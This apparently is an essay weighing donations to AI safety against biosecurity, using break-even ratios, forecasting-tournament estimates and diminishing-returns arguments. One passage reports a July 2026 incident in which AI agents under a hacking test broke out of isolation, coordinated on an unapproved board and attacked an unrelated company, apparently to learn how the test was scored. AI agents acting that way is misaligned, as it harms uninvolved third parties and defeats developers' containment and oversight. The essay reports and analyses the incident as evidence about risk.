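The evidence is stronger for pandemics in general. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* begins its case with the Black Death, the 1918 flu and COVID-19. Most teams in the 2022 tournament also started from history. Williams reports that they usually estimated a past rate of 0.1–0.5% a year for diseases that kill over 1% of humanity within five years. The most common figures imply a 20–24% chance by 2100, though most forecasters gave lower estimates because medicine has improved.

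That evidence is of little use for estimating the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. For most questions about bioweapons, forecasters used a historical rate of zero because no attack had been large enough to count. The main exception was for state attacks killing at least 1,000 people, where they counted Japan's use of bioweapons in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the worst biological outcomes also vary more than those for AI. The highest in Williams's list is 330 times the lowest, while Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'. Extinction from a pandemic is at least as speculative as extinction from AI, even though pandemics themselves are familiar.

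### How far confidence in AI risk must fall

Suppose a donor thinks the case for AI risk may be mistaken, and puts the risk at 25% if the case is right and zero if it is wrong. The biological risk is 2% either way. With Coefficient Giving's budgets and equal tractability, the two fields are equally good choices when the AI risk, averaged over both possibilities, is 13%. Biosecurity therefore becomes the better choice once the donor's confidence in the case for AI risk falls below 53%. The table shows the average AI risk below which biosecurity is the better choice under other assumptions.

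| Spending on AI safety and biosecurity | A doubling removes half as large a share in biosecurity | The same share | Twice as large a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion and $150 million | 6.7% | 13% | 27% |
| $1 billion and $225 million | 4.4% | 8.9% | 18% |
| $1.8 billion and $1.6 billion | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

A donor who puts AI risk at 10% and thinks the fields equally tractable should choose biosecurity on the budgets in the top row and AI safety on those in the row below. The two rows differ only in whether they count biosecurity's grants for the rest of the year. The robustness argument can succeed with ordinary doubts about AI, but a small change in what the budgets include can make it fail.

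The answer also depends on the doubts being only about AI. If a donor distrusts all arguments about human extinction and halves both estimates, they become 12.5% and 1%, and the break-even ratio is still 1.9. Broad scepticism like the superforecasters' even favours AI safety. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk, so their estimates are not a clear reason to doubt AI risk alone.

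A commenter on the Institute's announcement suspects that personality explains part of the disagreement between high and low estimates. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the commenter thinks the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If personality does play a part, it would affect what people think about both risks.

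Doubts about AI can also lower the estimate of biological risk. If half of the 2% comes from people who use AI to make a pathogen, a donor who expects AI progress to stall should lower that half as well. If a stall would remove all AI risk and half of biological risk, biosecurity becomes the better choice only when the donor's confidence that AI progress will continue falls below 36%, instead of 53%. The robustness argument best suits a donor who expects powerful AI but thinks it will obey people. This donor has no such reason to lower the biological estimate, because obedient AI could still help an attacker.

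Biosecurity saves lives even if fears of extinction are wrong, but how much this matters depends on what the donor values. With Coefficient Giving's budgets and the superforecasters' estimates for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the break-even ratio is 0.4. Biosecurity looks much better on these estimates than on the superforecasters' estimates for extinction. Adding the 1% that Hadshar lists for natural pathogens brings the biological total to 1.8%, close to the 2.13% for AI. But a donor who includes natural pandemics must also count much more of the $130 billion the world already spends on outbreaks.

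### What 2026 has done to doubts about AI

Hadshar lists the arguments that sceptics made in the 2022 tournament. Some expected powerful AI to arrive late or thought progress would need new breakthroughs. Others thought AI would have no ill intent, or that people would not let it control critical systems. Some argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people in remote places.

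The argument that progress would be slow has weakened most. The Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on four questions about AI progress that had resolved by mid-2025, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability. Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving says she now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, partly because of the rise of AI coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies. She is still uncertain, and thinks most of the organisation's AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late.

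Agreeing that AI will progress quickly would remove only part of the disagreement. Even when the superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2200 was 3%. Most of their doubt was about what such systems would do.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is evidence on that point. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems without authorisation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board.

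This counts strongly against the idea that AI agents will stay within the limits their developers set, or that many agents will fail to coordinate. It also makes the absence of ill intent less reassuring. The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and they didn't need to hate anyone or want power for its own sake to do so. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

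But the same finding limits what the attack shows about takeover, because agents that break rules to understand a test may have no lasting goal that would lead them to seize power. The attack also did not show that they could resist a determined attempt to shut them down or survive without people to run power stations and repair computers. Killing or permanently controlling everyone is as hard as it was in 2022. The attack may even have reduced the risk, if developers contain their agents better as a result.

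How far a sceptic should move depends on how much more likely such an attack was if the case for AI risk is right than if it is wrong. A donor who was 30% confident in that case before July should now be 46% confident if the attack was twice as likely given a real danger of takeover, and 63% confident if it was four times as likely. Assuming Coefficient Giving's budgets and equal tractability, the donor should switch from biosecurity to AI safety at 53% confidence, which requires the attack to have been about 2.7 times as likely. A factor of two seems easier to defend than a factor of four, because careless testing could produce such an attack even if AI systems never tried to take over.

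### When to divide the money

For a donor who wants to reduce existential risk as much as possible, uncertainty about its size is not by itself a reason to fund both fields, though people often say it is. A donor who thinks AI risk is equally likely to be 5% or 45% should divide money exactly as one who is sure it is 25%, as long as tractability is the same in both cases.

The share of AI risk that extra money removes may depend on how high the risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 45%, because AI systems are very hard to control, or 5%, because the problem is easier. Doubling the budget removes 2% of the risk in the first case and 10% in the second. This lowers the risk by 0.9 or 0.5 percentage points, or 0.7 on average. Multiplying the average risk of 25% by the average share of 6% would give 1.5 points, about twice as much. A donor who expects money to remove a smaller share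 of the risk when the risk is higher should therefore give less to AI safety than the average estimates suggest.

The best reason to divide money between the fields is that returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, a funder who controls all the money should give each field an amount proportional to its risk times its tractability (R · k). With equal tractability and risks of 25% from AI and 2% from engineered pandemics, biosecurity should get 7% of the total. If doubling spending removes twice as large a share of the risk in biosecurity as in AI, biosecurity should get 14%. Coefficient Giving's $150 million for biosecurity is 13% of its $1.15 billion total for the two fields.

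These shares apply to total spending across both fields, not to each new grant. If AI safety starts with $1 billion and biosecurity with $150 million, a funder who thinks the fields are equally tractable should give the next $875 million to AI safety before adding anything to biosecurity. A funder who thinks biosecurity is twice as tractable should give it the next $10 million, then split further money at about $6 for AI safety to $1 for biosecurity. A $10,000 donation is too small to change the value of the next dollar in either field, so the donor should normally give all of it to the field where that dollar does more good.

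Even with diminishing returns, supporting more than one cause is not always worthwhile. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that the returns to AI work are so high that, even after diminishing, they would far exceed those of the next-best cause. If that cause is biosecurity, the break-even ratio of 1.9 gives the claim little support, though a ratio of 34 would support it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than in ordinary markets. If returns instead increase because projects achieve little below a certain size, splitting a budget could leave both fields with projects too small to succeed.

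The two risks also interact. *When causes multiply* argues that focusing on one cause makes sense when benefits simply add together, which is not true of many causes. Humanity has to survive both dangers, and if they are independent, its chance of doing so is 0.75 × 0.98, or 73.5%. Removing one percentage point of AI risk then raises that chance by 0.98 points, while removing one point of biological risk raises it by only 0.75, because AI might still cause a catastrophe. This raises the break-even ratio from 1.9 to about 2.5. Here the interaction favours work on the larger risk, but it is a strong argument against biosecurity only for people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely.

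Some donors split their money between the two fields because they would hate for all of it to achieve nothing. Splitting makes that less likely, but it does little to make humanity's overall effort more balanced, because other people already fund both.

Uncertainty gives large funders a reason to keep both fields going if they expect to learn more. A field that has lost its specialists could not expand quickly if new evidence showed its risk to be larger than previously thought. A funder might therefore pay to keep a biosecurity team together even when the next dollar looks slightly better spent on AI safety. Preserving the ability to expand may take much less than half the budget, and this argument justifies only that amount.
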